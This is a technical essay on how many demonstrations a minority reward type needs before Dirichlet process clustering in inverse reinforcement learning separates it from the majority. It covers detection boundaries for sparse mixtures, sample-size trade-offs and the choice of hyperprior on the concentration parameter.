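Each choice supplies more evidence in a well-chosen situation. If the majority goes left 95% of the time and the minority 5%, a minority choice supplies 2.65 nats, as much as seven choices in the original example. Five people among 100 would then reach even odds after about two choices each, instead of 12.

An experimenter who can choose the situations people face should therefore look for ones in which the suspected types would disagree sharply and each would choose reliably. This requires some idea of what the minority wants, so it works better for checking a suspicion than for discovering a group nobody suspected. When people choose their own situations, members of the minority also have to enter the ones that distinguish them from the majority.

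*Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (Lee, Jedra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using such situations. It studies sequences of states without actions or rewards, where each sequence comes from one of several unknown random processes. An earlier algorithm by Kausik and colleagues relies on each pair of processes having one frequently visited state from which they behave differently. If visits to that state become half as frequent, the algorithm's guarantee requires sequences eight times as long. Lee and colleagues' algorithm instead ends by comparing likelihoods, which add up the evidence from every state. If the processes are known and only one state distinguishes them, halving the visits to that state halves the evidence, so sequences twice as long make up for the loss.

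Demonstrations from a second environment can distinguish reward types that more data from the first cannot. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) considers two experts who have the same reward but act in environments with different dynamics, or discount the future differently. It gives a condition, which an analyst can check from the two environments, under which the experts' behaviour determines the reward up to a constant. When it holds, two reward types that behave identically in the first environment must behave differently in the second, unless their rewards differ only by a constant.

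However, Rolland and colleagues prove that this condition always fails when the state includes something that changes entirely on its own, as the weather does. In that case, no number of experts can determine the reward.

### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying D by the number of choices may seem wrong for trajectories because the steps are not independent observations. Where a person stands at step 10 depends on what they did at step 9.

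The calculation does not need them to be. For any sequence of events, the probability of the whole is the probability of the first event, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If the policy model is right, the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the next action. The evidence from a trajectory is then exactly

Σ_t ln [P_min(a_t | s_t) / P_maj(a_t | s_t)]

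and its average is TD, provided that D weights the situations by how often minority members actually meet them during those T steps.

The random variation in each step's contribution is what remains after subtracting the average contribution for the current state. This remainder has a mean of zero whatever happened before, so the remainders from different steps are uncorrelated. Zhu and colleagues use the same argument to prove how precisely trajectories determine a single reward.

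Dependence still makes the total evidence from a small group less predictable. Suppose both types act alike in the east wing of a building and differ in the west wing. If people stay in whichever wing they first enter, half of the minority may supply plenty of evidence and the other half none, although the average is the same as if everyone had walked through both wings. For a related reason, Lee and colleagues' guarantee weakens when a process takes a long time to move around its states.

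The calculation fails if the policy model is wrong. If a camera records a walker five times during one decision to turn left, the model counts five choices. Twelve recorded choices then represent only two or three decisions, but the computed evidence is as large as if there had been twelve. The standard deviation of that evidence is more than twice what the model implies, so coincidences among majority members look more convincing than they should. Habits and plans that last for several steps have a similar effect if the state doesn't record them.

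### What published theory says

No published theorem appears to give the number of demonstrations a minority reward type needs before a Dirichlet process or Pitman–Yor model separates it. The counts above come from arithmetic on one small example. Related results for simpler problems support parts of the condition.

Most of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning concerns a single reward. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) prove a lower bound on the samples needed to find all the rewards compatible with one expert's behaviour. The bound grows with the numbers of states and actions and with the cube of the planning horizon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) allows several experts, but the learner knows in advance how far each one falls short of the best behaviour, so it does not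 have to discover any groups.

Zhu and colleagues study unknown groups. They prove that the distribution of trajectories determines the rewards, temperatures and group shares if each trajectory has at least 2KHS − 1 steps, where K is the number of rewards, H the number of temperatures and S the number of states. This length is three choices per person for two rewards, one temperature and one state, and 639 for two rewards and two temperatures on their 80-state grid. Shorter trajectories may be enough, since the proof shows only that this length suffices. The result also assumes that the learner knows the distribution exactly, as it would with unlimited demonstrators, so an analyst can't use it to judge whether five people are too few.

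*Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) covers people who compare options according to one of several unknown sets of preferences. The sample size in its guarantee is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share. Other things equal, the guarantee requires a sample ten times as large when that share is 5% as when it is 50%.

Lee and colleagues' lower bound is the closest match to the condition here. Any algorithm that also works for slightly different group sizes needs TD to grow at least as fast as ln N to assign every sequence correctly as the number of sequences N grows. For a group of fixed size, the splitting penalty per member also grows at the rate of ln N. This agreement suggests that much of the penalty a Dirichlet process places on a small group comes from the difficulty of the problem itself, which another prior would not remove.

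The constants in the bound are too loose for planning a study, though. With 100 people, a minority of five, one permitted mistake and a 5% chance of failure, the bound requires only that four times the evidence in a trajectory reach 0.14 nats, and a single choice supplies more than enough evidence for that.

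## Knowing that a group exists and knowing who belongs to it

The counts in the last section compare two partitions, one that separates the right people and one that merges everybody into a single group. But the posterior distribution covers every partition, and many of them contain a second group. Their combined probability can exceed that of the merged partition even when each one is less probable than it.

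Suppose that two of 100 demonstrators each have records that are 60 times more likely under a second reward function than under the majority's. At α = 1, the prior odds of putting one particular person in a separate cluster, rather than keeping everyone in a single cluster, are 1/99, so the posterior odds are 60/99, or 0.61, for each of the two. Putting both in one new cluster has prior odds of 1/9,702 and a likelihood ratio of 60 × 60, so its posterior odds are 0.37. The single-cluster partition is more probable than each of these three alternatives. But their odds add up to 1.58, and partitions that separate other people can only increase that total. A second group therefore probably exists, although a program that reports only the most probable partition will show a single cluster.

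The full sum has a simple form. Let L_i be the likelihood ratio for person i's whole record, with the second reward in the numerator and the majority's in the denominator. The prior odds for a minority of b people contain the factor Γ(b)Γ(N − b)/Γ(N), which equals the integral of q^(b−1)(1 − q)^(N−b−1) from 0 to 1. For two given rewards, adding the posterior odds over every possible minority therefore gives

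α ∫ [(1 − q + qL_1) × … × (1 − q + qL_N)] / [q(1 − q)] dq

apart from two terms for the cases in which one of the groups is empty. The product in square brackets is the likelihood ratio for a population in which each person independently has the second reward with probability q. Adding up the partitions thus tests whether the population is a mixture of two types, without deciding who belongs to which. Statisticians call this mixture detection, and it can succeed with much less evidence per person than it takes to name the members.

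### When the most probable partition separates the group

Rajkowski's limit for the most probable partition, which we met when discussing the splitting penalty, gives a rule for naming members. Suppose each demonstrator's record boils down to one score, such as an average over many choices, and the scores within each group follow a normal distribution with the same known spread. In the limit, the most probable partition maximises

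½ Σ P(G) m_G² + Σ P(G) ln P(G)

where P(G) is the share of demonstrators in cluster G and m_G is their average score, in units of the standard deviation within a group. Take two groups whose averages differ by δ standard deviations, with shares p and 1 − p. Separating them raises the first sum by ½p(1 − p)δ². It lowers the second sum by the entropy H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Separation therefore wins if

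δ² > 2H(p) / [p(1 − p)]

With normal scores, a minority member's record favours the minority's distribution over the majority's by δ²/2 nats on average, so δ²/2 corresponds to TD. When p is small, H(p) is close to p ln(1/p) + p, and the condition becomes

TD > ln(1/p) + 1

This is the splitting penalty per member that we derived from Stirling's formula. The next table shows how good the approximation is.

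| Minority's share (p) | δ needed | δ²/2 (nats) | ln(1/p) + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 3.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% | 4.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

In the left-or-right example, where each choice supplies 0.38 nats, a 5% minority reaches its threshold after 10 or 11 choices per person. A 0.1% minority is 50 times rarer but needs only about twice as many choices, 21 per person.

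The derivation assumes that the learner assigns everyone to their true group, which it can't do if the groups' scores overlap. Rajkowski proves that clusters in the most probable partition never overlap, so with one score per person, two clusters must be separated by a cut at a single value, with everyone above it in one cluster and everyone below it in the other. One of his examples has two equally large groups with averages 2.02 standard deviations apart, and a model given the correct spread. Cutting halfway between the averages scores −0.0046 and a single cluster scores zero, so with enough data the single cluster is more probable. By the same calculation, the cut becomes more probable when the averages are about 2.03 standard deviations apart, a little below the 2.4 in the table. At 2.03, the cut puts about 15% of each group on the wrong side.

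Like α, the spread of the base distribution does not affect the limit, which Rajkowski calls somewhat surprising. The assumed spread within a cluster affects it strongly. If the scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the assumed standard deviation within a cluster is 0.1, the most probable partition has five or six clusters, although there is only one population. For demonstrations, the spread of a person's record follows from the assumption that choices are independent, so counting one decision as five choices has the same effect as assuming too small a spread and can split a single reward type into several clusters.

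Rajkowski also proves that, when the scores are bounded, every cluster in the most probable partition contains at least a fixed share of the demonstrators as N grows. A group that stays at five people therefore eventually stops having its own cluster, unless its members supply more choices.

These theorems apply to normal clusters with a fixed spread, and the result about the limit also requires continuous, bounded data. Counts of left and right choices are not continuous, and Rajkowski doubts that the proofs would extend to other kinds of data. For choices, the exact calculation in the last section supports the rule better. In that calculation, 50 people among 1,000 reached even odds at 11.3 choices each. The rule gives 10.5 because it leaves out the penalty for learning the second reward and the majority's ability to adjust.

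The most probable partition can be a poor summary even when it is correct. Rajkowski simulated three groups that did not overlap and noted that, when the model assumes a large spread within clusters, a partition drawn from the posterior will probably not resemble the most probable one. The data then affect the posterior less, so partitions with clusters of the same sizes have similar probabilities.

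### What repeated choices reveal about a population

A learner can find out that people differ without knowing much about any one of them. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) explains this with coins. If we toss each of many coins twice, and the coins have different biases, we see more matching pairs than if all the coins were alike.

The same happens with left-or-right choices. If everyone went left 78% of the time, 34.3% of people making two choices would go left once and right once. With the 5% minority, only 32.8% would. Among 100 people, the difference is one or two people, well within chance. Among 10,000, it is 152 people, or 4.4 standard errors, which is strong evidence that a single reward type can't explain the data.

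But two choices provide only 0.76 nats per minority member, less than a fifth of what the membership rule requires. No partition of these 10,000 people does better than putting everyone in one group. The most promising alternative puts everyone who went right twice in a separate group. Per demonstrator, this improves the fit by 0.18 nats but lowers the log prior by 0.22.

Two choices per person also give little information about the second group, because they determine only the average share of left choices and how much that share varies between people. A population in which half the people go left 87% of the time and the other half 69% would produce the same pairs of choices as the 95-to-5 population. A third choice per person can distinguish the two populations, which matches the minimum of three in Zhu and colleagues' theorem for two rewards.

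Adding more people can't fully make up for having few trials per person. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) studies N individuals, each with their own success probability and t trials. The error is the average distance the estimated probabilities would have to move to match the true ones. If t is below a constant times ln N, the best achievable error is of order 1/t, however large N is.

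Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2013), in *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means*, work out how much variance a second group must add for a test to detect it. They again assume normal scores, but not that the analyst knows the majority's average. A second group adds p(1 − p)δ² to the variance of the scores. With only one group, the variance measured in a sample of N people fluctuates by about √(2/N), so a simple test of the variance can detect a second group once the added variance exceeds some constant divided by √N. No test can lower this threshold by more than a constant factor.

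Under this rule, detecting a minority half as large takes four times as many people. Detecting one whose average is half as far from the majority's takes 16 times as many. The task is easier if the analyst already knows the majority's average, because even a small shift in the overall average then reveals the group. Without that knowledge, the analyst can't tell whether the shift comes from a minority or from a majority with a slightly different average.

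More people can compensate for weak individual evidence as long as the minority's share stays well above 1/√N, which is far more than 100 people among 10,000, or far more than 1,000 among a million. A smaller group can be detected only if δ is fairly large, and the best evidence for it comes from a few unusual records, which barely change the overall variance.

A group is harder to detect when records have many features. *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection* (2015) finds that, for shares above 1/√N, the separation required for detection grows like d^(1/4), where d is the number of dimensions, so going from one dimension to 16 roughly doubles it.

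### One choice per person

Adding people doesn't help when each makes only one choice, because there are never two choices by the same person to compare. Many human feedback datasets come close to this case because they don't record who made each comparison. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies such anonymous comparisons between two options. The data can't show whether disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, and the paper points out that a better estimator would not change this.

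*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous preferences do not determine even the population's expected reward. As in the left-or-right example, once the minority never goes left, its dislike of left can grow by any amount without changing the data.

Richer answers can supply some of the missing evidence. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that recommends ternary or otherwise enriched feedback for this reason. Ranking three options amounts to making several comparisons, so even a single ranking shows which preferences go together in the same person. The easier remedy is to store an identifier that links each person's choices, where privacy rules allow it.

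### The detection boundary for very small groups

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, consider groups with fewer than √N members. Most of the N scores come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a few come from one with mean δ. They write the minority's share as p = N^(−s) and the difference as δ = √(2r ln N), so that s measures how rare the group is and r how distinctive. (Their own symbol for s is β.) Building on earlier results by the statistician Ingster, they give the smallest r at which a test can reliably detect the group as N grows:

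r\* = s − 1/2, if 1/2 < s ≤ 3/4

r\* = (1 − √(1 − s))², if 3/4 < s < 1

Below this boundary every method fails, even one that knows p, δ and the majority's distribution exactly, so no choice of prior can help a group that lies below it. A real learner must also estimate the majority's behaviour, so the boundary is its best case. Having to do so makes little difference for very rare groups, since Laurent and colleagues find the same boundary when the majority's average is unknown.

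Donoho and Jin's test, higher criticism, takes its name from a story told by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, and a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels of significance and uses the largest excess over chance. It reaches the detection boundary without requiring the group's size or distinctiveness as inputs.

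The next table applies the formula to 10,000 demonstrators and compares it with two thresholds for naming members.

| Minority among 10,000 | s | δ to detect the group | δ for the most probable partition to separate it | δ to sort everyone correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 0.5 | 0 in the formula, about 2 in practice | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| 10 people | 0.75 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 1 person | 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

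The zero for 100 people means only that the required δ no longer grows with ln N. A difference of 2 would raise the variance of the scores by 2.8 standard errors, which is enough to notice. For a group of one, knowing that the group exists and knowing who belongs to it are the same problem, because that person's record is the only evidence of the group.

The last column uses a rough calculation. Avoiding every mistake requires the minority's least typical member to stand out from the majority's most extreme one, so δ must exceed about √(2 ln N) + √(2 ln b). This threshold is higher for a group of 100 than for a group of ten because a bigger group has more members who might look ordinary. *Variable selection with Hamming loss* (2015) draws the same distinction between exact recovery, with no mistakes, and "almost full" recovery, with few mistakes relative to the group's size.

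*Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (2014) maps these possibilities in a diagram. In the region between the detection boundary and the line r = s, a group is detectable but no method can identify most of its members. The condition r > s is the same as δ²/2 > ln(1/p), which is the main term of the membership rule for the Dirichlet process. The prior's threshold for identifying members is therefore close to the limit for any method. A prior that required less evidence could separate the group earlier, but it would put many people in the wrong cluster.

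### Detection with real choices

Donoho and Jin's formula assumes normal scores, but demonstrations are sequences of choices. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) derives the boundary for much more general distributions. It depends on the squared Hellinger distance between the mixture's distribution and the majority's, which compares the square roots of the two sets of probabilities. Detection succeeds if this distance is much larger than 1/N and fails if it is much smaller. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) extends the result to several measurements per person, or to structured data such as graphs. An analyst can then use the likelihood ratio of a whole trajectory instead of reducing the trajectory to one score.

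In the left-or-right example, detecting a minority of ten among 10,000 takes about seven choices per person by Kotekal's formula, compared with the 21 needed to name the members. At this boundary, the most informative records have about 90% right choices, although a typical minority member goes right only 60% of the time. Records at 60% are more common in the minority, but the majority is so large that it produces too many of them by chance for the minority's to stand out. Donoho and Jin found the same pattern with normal scores. For weak signals, the most informative scores are at 2δ rather than at δ, the typical minority score.

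But the formula describes the limit as N grows, and seven choices each are too few for 10,000 people. With seven, we would expect 3.7 majority members and 1.6 minority members to go right at least six times. That total of 5.3 is too close to the 3.7 expected from the majority alone to reveal a second group. With 12 choices each, we would expect about 0.6 majority members and 2.3 minority members to go right at least nine times. Only about one in 40 populations with no minority would contain three or more such people, so finding three would give the analyst reasonable grounds to suspect a second group. The analyst would still not know who most of its members are, because seven or eight of the ten would have gone right fewer than nine times.

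Donoho and Jin give a similar warning. In one of their cases just inside the detectable region, the expected signal for a million units is 1.64, below the chance level of about 2.29. With ten billion units, the expected signal rises only to 2.29, still below the chance level of 2.50.

### Estimating what the group wants

Detecting a second type does not reveal its reward function, and the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on how different the groups are. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Separation in Finite Gaussian Mixtures*, bound the error of the maximum likelihood estimate of the groups' averages and shares. For two groups that lie close together, the bound is proportional to

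1 / (p δ³ √N)

up to a logarithmic factor. To keep it constant when the minority's share halves, an analyst needs four times as many people. When the separation halves, the analyst needs 64 times as many.

With enough data, the bound no longer depends on p. This offers limited reassurance for a small group, because the error measure weights each group's error by its share. An error of one unit in a 1% minority's average adds only 0.01 to the total.

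These figures assume that the analyst knows there are two groups. If the analyst fits more groups than exist, the error in Nguyen and colleagues' bound shrinks like N^(−1/4) instead of N^(−1/2), although they use a slightly different error measure for this case. Halving the error then takes 16 times as many people instead of four times as many. The number of groups is also unknown under a Dirichlet process prior, so the error may shrink similarly slowly there.

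Ohn and Lin (2020), in *Optimal Bayesian estimation of Gaussian mixtures with growing number of components*, prove that the posterior finds the right number of groups if the smallest separation between groups, multiplied by the smallest group's share, exceeds a threshold. For two groups, this threshold falls at a rate close to N^(−1/6), so increasing the number of people tenfold lowers it by less than a third. The theorem requires a prior that penalises extra groups more heavily as N grows, which a Dirichlet process does not do.

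Their simulations show that such caution can lead a method to miss a real group. One simulated population had four groups with averages at −3, −1, 1 and 3 and standard deviations of 1, and the group at −1 made up 10% of the population. With samples of 250 to 2,000, the method with the growing penalty tended to find only three groups, which in the largest samples meant missing a group of about 200 people. The missing group was two standard deviations from its larger neighbour at −3, while the membership rule would require about 2.5 for two groups of those relative sizes.

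### More people or more choices

An analyst with a fixed budget can ask many people for a few choices each or a few people for many. Let M = NT be the total number of choices. In the left-or-right example, two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.044, because people differ in how often they go right. The expected excess in the variation between people, in standard errors, is then about

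0.044 × √(M(T − 1)/2)

For a fixed budget, this grows with T, so asking each person for more choices makes it easier both to detect the group and to identify its members, provided the sample contains any. The next table shows different ways to divide 1,200 choices when the minority share is 5%.

| People | Choices each | Expected minority members | Chance of including none | Excess variation (standard errors) | Evidence per member (nats) |
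|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 60 | under 0.1% | none | 0.4 |
| 600 | 2 | 30 | under 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 4 | 15 | under 0.1% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 12 | 5 | 0.6% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 24 | 2.5 | 8% | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| 20 | 60 | 1 | 36% | 8.3 | 23 |

With 300 people, the analyst would probably miss the group, although the sample contains 15 of its members. With 100 people, the variation is clear and the evidence per member just passes the membership rule's threshold of 4.0 nats. With 20 people, the evidence about each person is very strong, but more than a third of such samples contain no minority member, and the average of 8.3 standard errors includes those samples. A sample of 50 to 100 people looks best, and I would lean towards 100 if the aim is to learn what the group wants, not just to find one of its members.

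Rarer groups require larger samples. If a group makes up a share p of the population, a sample needs about 3/p people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member, which is 3,000 people for a share of 0.1%. Each of them would have to make about 21 choices before the learner could identify the members.

Collecting the choices in two stages requires far fewer of them. Suppose ten people among 10,000 belong to the minority. Asking everyone for 21 choices would take 210,000 choices in total. The analyst could instead ask everyone for six, then ask for 20 more from those who went right at least three times. About 990 majority members and eight of the ten minority members would pass this screen, bringing the total to about 80,000. Those eight would each have supplied 26 choices, which provide 9.9 nats on average, more than the 7.9 that the rule requires.

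The screen works because the analyst knows that going right is unusual in this population. When records have many features, people can be unusual in many ways, and a screen for one way will miss a group that differs in another.

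## The concentration parameter and its hyperprior

The counts so far assume that α is 1. Multiplying α by ten reduces the splitting penalty by 2.3 nats whatever the group's size, so the reduction per person is smaller in a larger group. The next table repeats the exact calculation for the left-or-right example with three values of α. Its last three columns give the number of choices per person at which separating the group reaches even odds.

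| α | Expected clusters among 100 people | One person among 100 | Five among 100 | 50 among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 21.9 | 13.4 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 24.4 | 8.6 | 10.7 | 11.2 |

When α is raised from 1 to 10, a lone dissenter needs nearly seven fewer choices to be recognised, while each member of a group of five needs only 1.3 fewer. Dividing the 2.3 nats (ln 10) contributed by the increase in α by 0.38 nats per choice would give a reduction of about six for the lone dissenter. The actual reduction is larger because the dissenter's choices supply less than 0.38 nats each while the learner is still learning that person's preferences.

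This saving requires a prior under which the expected number of clusters among 100 people is 24. An analyst who believes there are two or three reward types would have to misstate that belief to need one fewer choice from each of five people.

### Why the number of clusters depends on α

A partition with K clusters has a prior probability proportional to α^K, so α has a modest effect on any one group and a large effect on the total number of clusters. Raising α from 1 to 5 multiplies the odds of eight clusters against four by 5⁴, or 625. *Bayesian nonparametric modeling of latent partitions via Stirling-gamma priors* (Zito, Rigon and Dunson, 2023) gives an example with 800 data points from four well-separated groups. The most probable number of clusters was four with α fixed at 1 and eight with α fixed at 5.

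Escobar and West (1995) found a similar dependence in the velocities of 82 galaxies. Raising α from 0.5 to 2 increased the probable number of clusters, but they detected no change in the predicted distribution of velocities. A learner therefore needs a precise α to infer how many reward types exist, but may not need one if it only has to predict what the next person will do.

An analyst can work out the effect of a different fixed α without rerunning the model by multiplying the weight of each sampled partition by (new α/old α)^K, because α enters only through α^K. Reweighting the probabilities that Escobar and West published for α = 1 lowers the average number of clusters from about seven to just under six at α = 0.5. Reweighting can't recover a partition that the sampler never visited, so a group that was missing from the original run because the sampler got stuck will still be missing.

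### Learning α from the data

Escobar and West solved this by giving α a prior of its own, called a hyperprior, and letting the data adjust it. They used a gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers and has two parameters, a shape and a rate. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate. Gamma(1, 1) has a mean of 1, and Gamma(2, 4), which they used for the galaxies, has a mean of 0.5.

Once we know how many clusters there are, nothing else in the data tells us more about α. Neither the sizes of the clusters nor the choices of their members matter, because α multiplies the probability of every partition into K clusters by the same amount. The updated distribution is

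P(α | K) ∝ P(α) × α^K / [α(α + 1) … (α + N − 1)]

Escobar and West draw from it in two steps, which the sampler repeats after each pass through the data:

1. Draw an auxiliary number η between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution with parameters α + 1 and N.
2. Draw a new α from a gamma distribution whose rate is the original rate minus ln η. Its shape is the original shape plus either K or K − 1, and a random draw with known odds decides which.

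Suppose all 100 demonstrators are in one cluster and the hyperprior is Gamma(1, 1). Then η is usually around 0.01, so the next α is drawn from a gamma distribution with a rate of about 6 and a shape that is nearly always 1. The next α will average about 1/6, well below the hyperprior mean of 1.

A hyperprior makes the results less dependent on the analyst's first guess. In Zito and colleagues' example, two hyperpriors with very different means led to similar distributions for the number of clusters. They attribute this to the spread of the prior. With a small fixed α, the number of clusters approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which one parameter sets both the mean and the variance. Under their hyperprior, it approximately follows a negative binomial distribution, which can be much wider for the same mean, so the data can move the estimate further.

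### The first split costs more

The same flexibility makes it harder to separate the first minority. With a hyperprior, the prior probability of a partition is an average over α. When we divide the average for two clusters by the average for one, the cluster sizes give the same factor as before, and α is replaced by

∫ α² w(α) dα / ∫ α w(α) dα, where w(α) = P(α) / [α(α + 1) … (α + N − 1)]

This ratio is the mean of α given that everyone is in one cluster. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) derives the general version, in which the mean of α given the current number of clusters determines the odds of adding another cluster. We can call this mean the effective α.

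For Gamma(1, 1) and 100 demonstrators, numerical integration gives an effective α of 0.17 for the first split. Compared with fixing α at its mean of 1, this raises the splitting penalty for five people from 19.7 to 21.4 nats, and they need 13.1 choices each instead of 12.1. A lone dissenter needs 20.4 choices instead of 15.4. Gamma(1, 1) therefore requires more evidence here than the fixed α, although many analysts choose it because it looks vague.

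A single cluster among 100 people would be very unlikely if α were 1 or more. So if we start with everyone in one cluster, α is probably small, and a small α makes new clusters unlikely. The prior probability of a single cluster is 17% under Gamma(1, 1) and 1% when α is fixed at 1.

Ascolani and colleagues prove that the effective α falls roughly in proportion to 1/ln N. They use this to show that, under strong conditions, a model with a hyperprior on α can recover the true number of clusters where a model with a fixed α fails. With a Gamma(1, 1) hyperprior and 10,000 demonstrators, the effective α is about 0.095. The penalty for keeping a small group separate therefore grows slightly faster with N than it does when α is fixed.

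Some hyperpriors that were meant to be neutral are much worse for minorities. Several authors have used a gamma distribution with both parameters close to zero, because it approximates a prior that is uniform in ln α. *Prior selection for the precision parameter of Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (Vicentini and Jermyn, 2025) proves that the prior probability of a single cluster approaches 1 as both parameters approach zero. With both parameters at 0.01 and 100 demonstrators, that probability is 94%. The effective α for the first split is about 0.002, which adds 6.2 nats to the penalty. Five people then need 15.6 choices each, and a lone dissenter needs about 33.

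### Later splits cost less

Each cluster the learner accepts is evidence for a larger α, so the next one needs fewer demonstrations to be recognised. The table gives the effective α under Gamma(1, 1) with 100 demonstrators.

| Clusters already present | Effective α for one more | Change in penalty compared with α = 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | +1.7 |
| 2 | 0.36 | +1.0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | +0.6 |
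| 4 | 0.76 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 1.20 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 2.2 | −0.8 |

Once there are six or more clusters, a Gamma(1, 1) hyperprior on α makes a further split easier than fixing α = 1 does. A small group is therefore easier to recognise when the model has already found several clusters than when the group is the only exception to a uniform majority. This holds whether or not the existing clusters match real reward types.

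The differences in the last column are small compared with the 19.7-nat penalty for a group of five, but they can change the outcome for a lone dissenter, whose penalty at α = 1 is only 4.6 nats.

### Choosing a hyperprior from an expected count

Most analysts have no opinion about α, but they may have one about the number of reward types. Lee has turned this into a procedure for studies with a fixed number of units, which here would be demonstrators. The analyst first states an expected number of clusters, m, and an uncertainty about it, such as a range that should contain the number with 80% probability. Treating the number as roughly normal, half the width of that range divided by 1.28 gives its standard deviation, and squaring this gives the variance, v. A first guess at the gamma distribution is then

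shape = (m − 1)² / (v − m + 1), rate = (m − 1) ln N / (v − m + 1)

This guess can be far off, so Lee's software adjusts it until the mean and variance match their targets at the actual N. With 50 units, a target mean of 5 and a target variance of 10, the first guess is Gamma(2.67, 2.61) and the adjusted prior is Gamma(1.41, 1.08).

Some statements about the number of clusters are too precise for any prior on α to match. With 100 units, Lee can match "between 3 and 10 clusters" at 80% probability, but not at 95%. The 95% statement implies that the number of clusters has a variance of 3.2, but when the expected number is 6.5, the variance is at least 4.5 even if α is known exactly.

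The last step is to check what the hyperprior implies about the sizes of the groups in the whole population. Lee uses the probability that a randomly chosen unit belongs to a component with more than half of the population:

[rate / (rate + ln 2)]^shape

A Gamma(1, 1) prior implies about 4.8 expected clusters among 100 units, but their sizes are often unequal. The formula gives a 59% chance that a random unit is in a component holding more than half of the population. In the illustrations, Lee adjusts the prior when this probability exceeds 40%, which gives less dominance and a higher expected number of clusters.

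For small groups, the stated uncertainty about the number of clusters matters as well as the expected number. Two of Lee's priors for 100 units have the same expected count of five clusters, but one has a variance of 5 and the other a variance of 20. The effective α for the first split is 0.60 under the first prior and 0.12 under the second, a difference of about 1.6 nats. The less certain analyst gives more probability to values of α near zero, and so unintentionally makes the first minority harder to separate.

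Zito and colleagues propose a hyperprior, the Stirling-gamma distribution, that can be set without a numerical search. The ratio of two of its parameters is the expected number of clusters among a chosen number of people, and one of the two also controls how tightly the prior concentrates around that number. In simulations with two, four and six real groups, the Stirling-gamma and Gamma(2, 4) priors gave similar results, and both gave the correct number of groups the highest probability. The main advantage of the Stirling-gamma is that an analyst can see what it assumes.

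The choice of hyperprior matters most when each unit supplies little information. Lee simulated 100 sites whose effects came from 5, 10 or 30 components, with measurements so noisy that neighbouring components were hard to tell apart. Under Gamma(1, 1), the average estimated number of clusters was about 1.5 in all three cases, and the average posterior probability of a single cluster was about 72%. With a prior mean of 30 clusters, the average estimate for the 30-component data was about 25. The prior largely determined the estimates under both settings. A reward learner would have a similar problem if each demonstrator made only a few choices.

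### Should the prior depend on the sample size?

Vicentini and Jermyn object to choosing a hyperprior from an expected count because the count depends on how many people are in the sample. If the analyst keeps the expected count at five while N grows, the hyperprior has to change with each new batch of data, although the population is the same. There may also be no single N, as when a company fits a separate mixture in each of several countries, with different numbers of users but a common α.

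Their alternative starts from the components' shares of the population. They pick one component with probability equal to its share, then a second from the rest in the same way, and examine the joint distribution of the two shares. This distribution is highest where the two components make up the whole population if α is below 1, and where both shares are close to zero if α is above 2. An analyst can judge how plausible each pattern is and convert those judgements into a hyperprior. Giving equal probability to α below 1, between 1 and 2, and above 2 leads to Gamma(1.81, 1.04), whatever the sample size.

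They also show that a prior can look vague about the number of clusters and still be strongly informative about shares. Two of the count-based priors they examine put most of their probability on populations in which both shares are close to zero.

Lee accepts the objection for data that accumulate over time and for datasets that share one α. But Lee argues that in a study with a fixed set of units, the expected count should depend on the number of units, and that the check on population shares guards against the other problem. Vicentini and Jermyn themselves acknowledge that count-based priors are useful in some settings and suggest that an analyst could use both kinds of judgement.

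In the noisy simulation, Lee also tested a prior based on shares. With 30 components, it gave an average estimate of 3.4 clusters, and none of its 95% intervals contained 30. This is weaker evidence for count-based priors than it may appear, because Lee had set the competing prior's expected count to the true number, and an analyst who expected five clusters would also have got poor results with that prior.

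A reward learner that keeps recruiting demonstrators is closer to Vicentini and Jermyn's case. Recalibrating the hyperprior after each batch could change whether the learner recognises five people as a group, even though their own choices had not changed. Making the hyperprior independent of N would not remove this problem, because the splitting penalty and the effective α would still depend on N.

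### Measuring sensitivity

Any choice of hyperprior is partly arbitrary, so it is worth checking how much the conclusions depend on it. In *Evaluating Sensitivity to the Stick-Breaking Prior in Bayesian Nonparametrics*, Giordano, Liu and colleagues (2021) developed a fast check for models fitted by variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. They fit the model once, calculate how the optimum would shift if α changed slightly, and extrapolate linearly to other values of α. In their tests, this was about ten times as fast as refitting the model.

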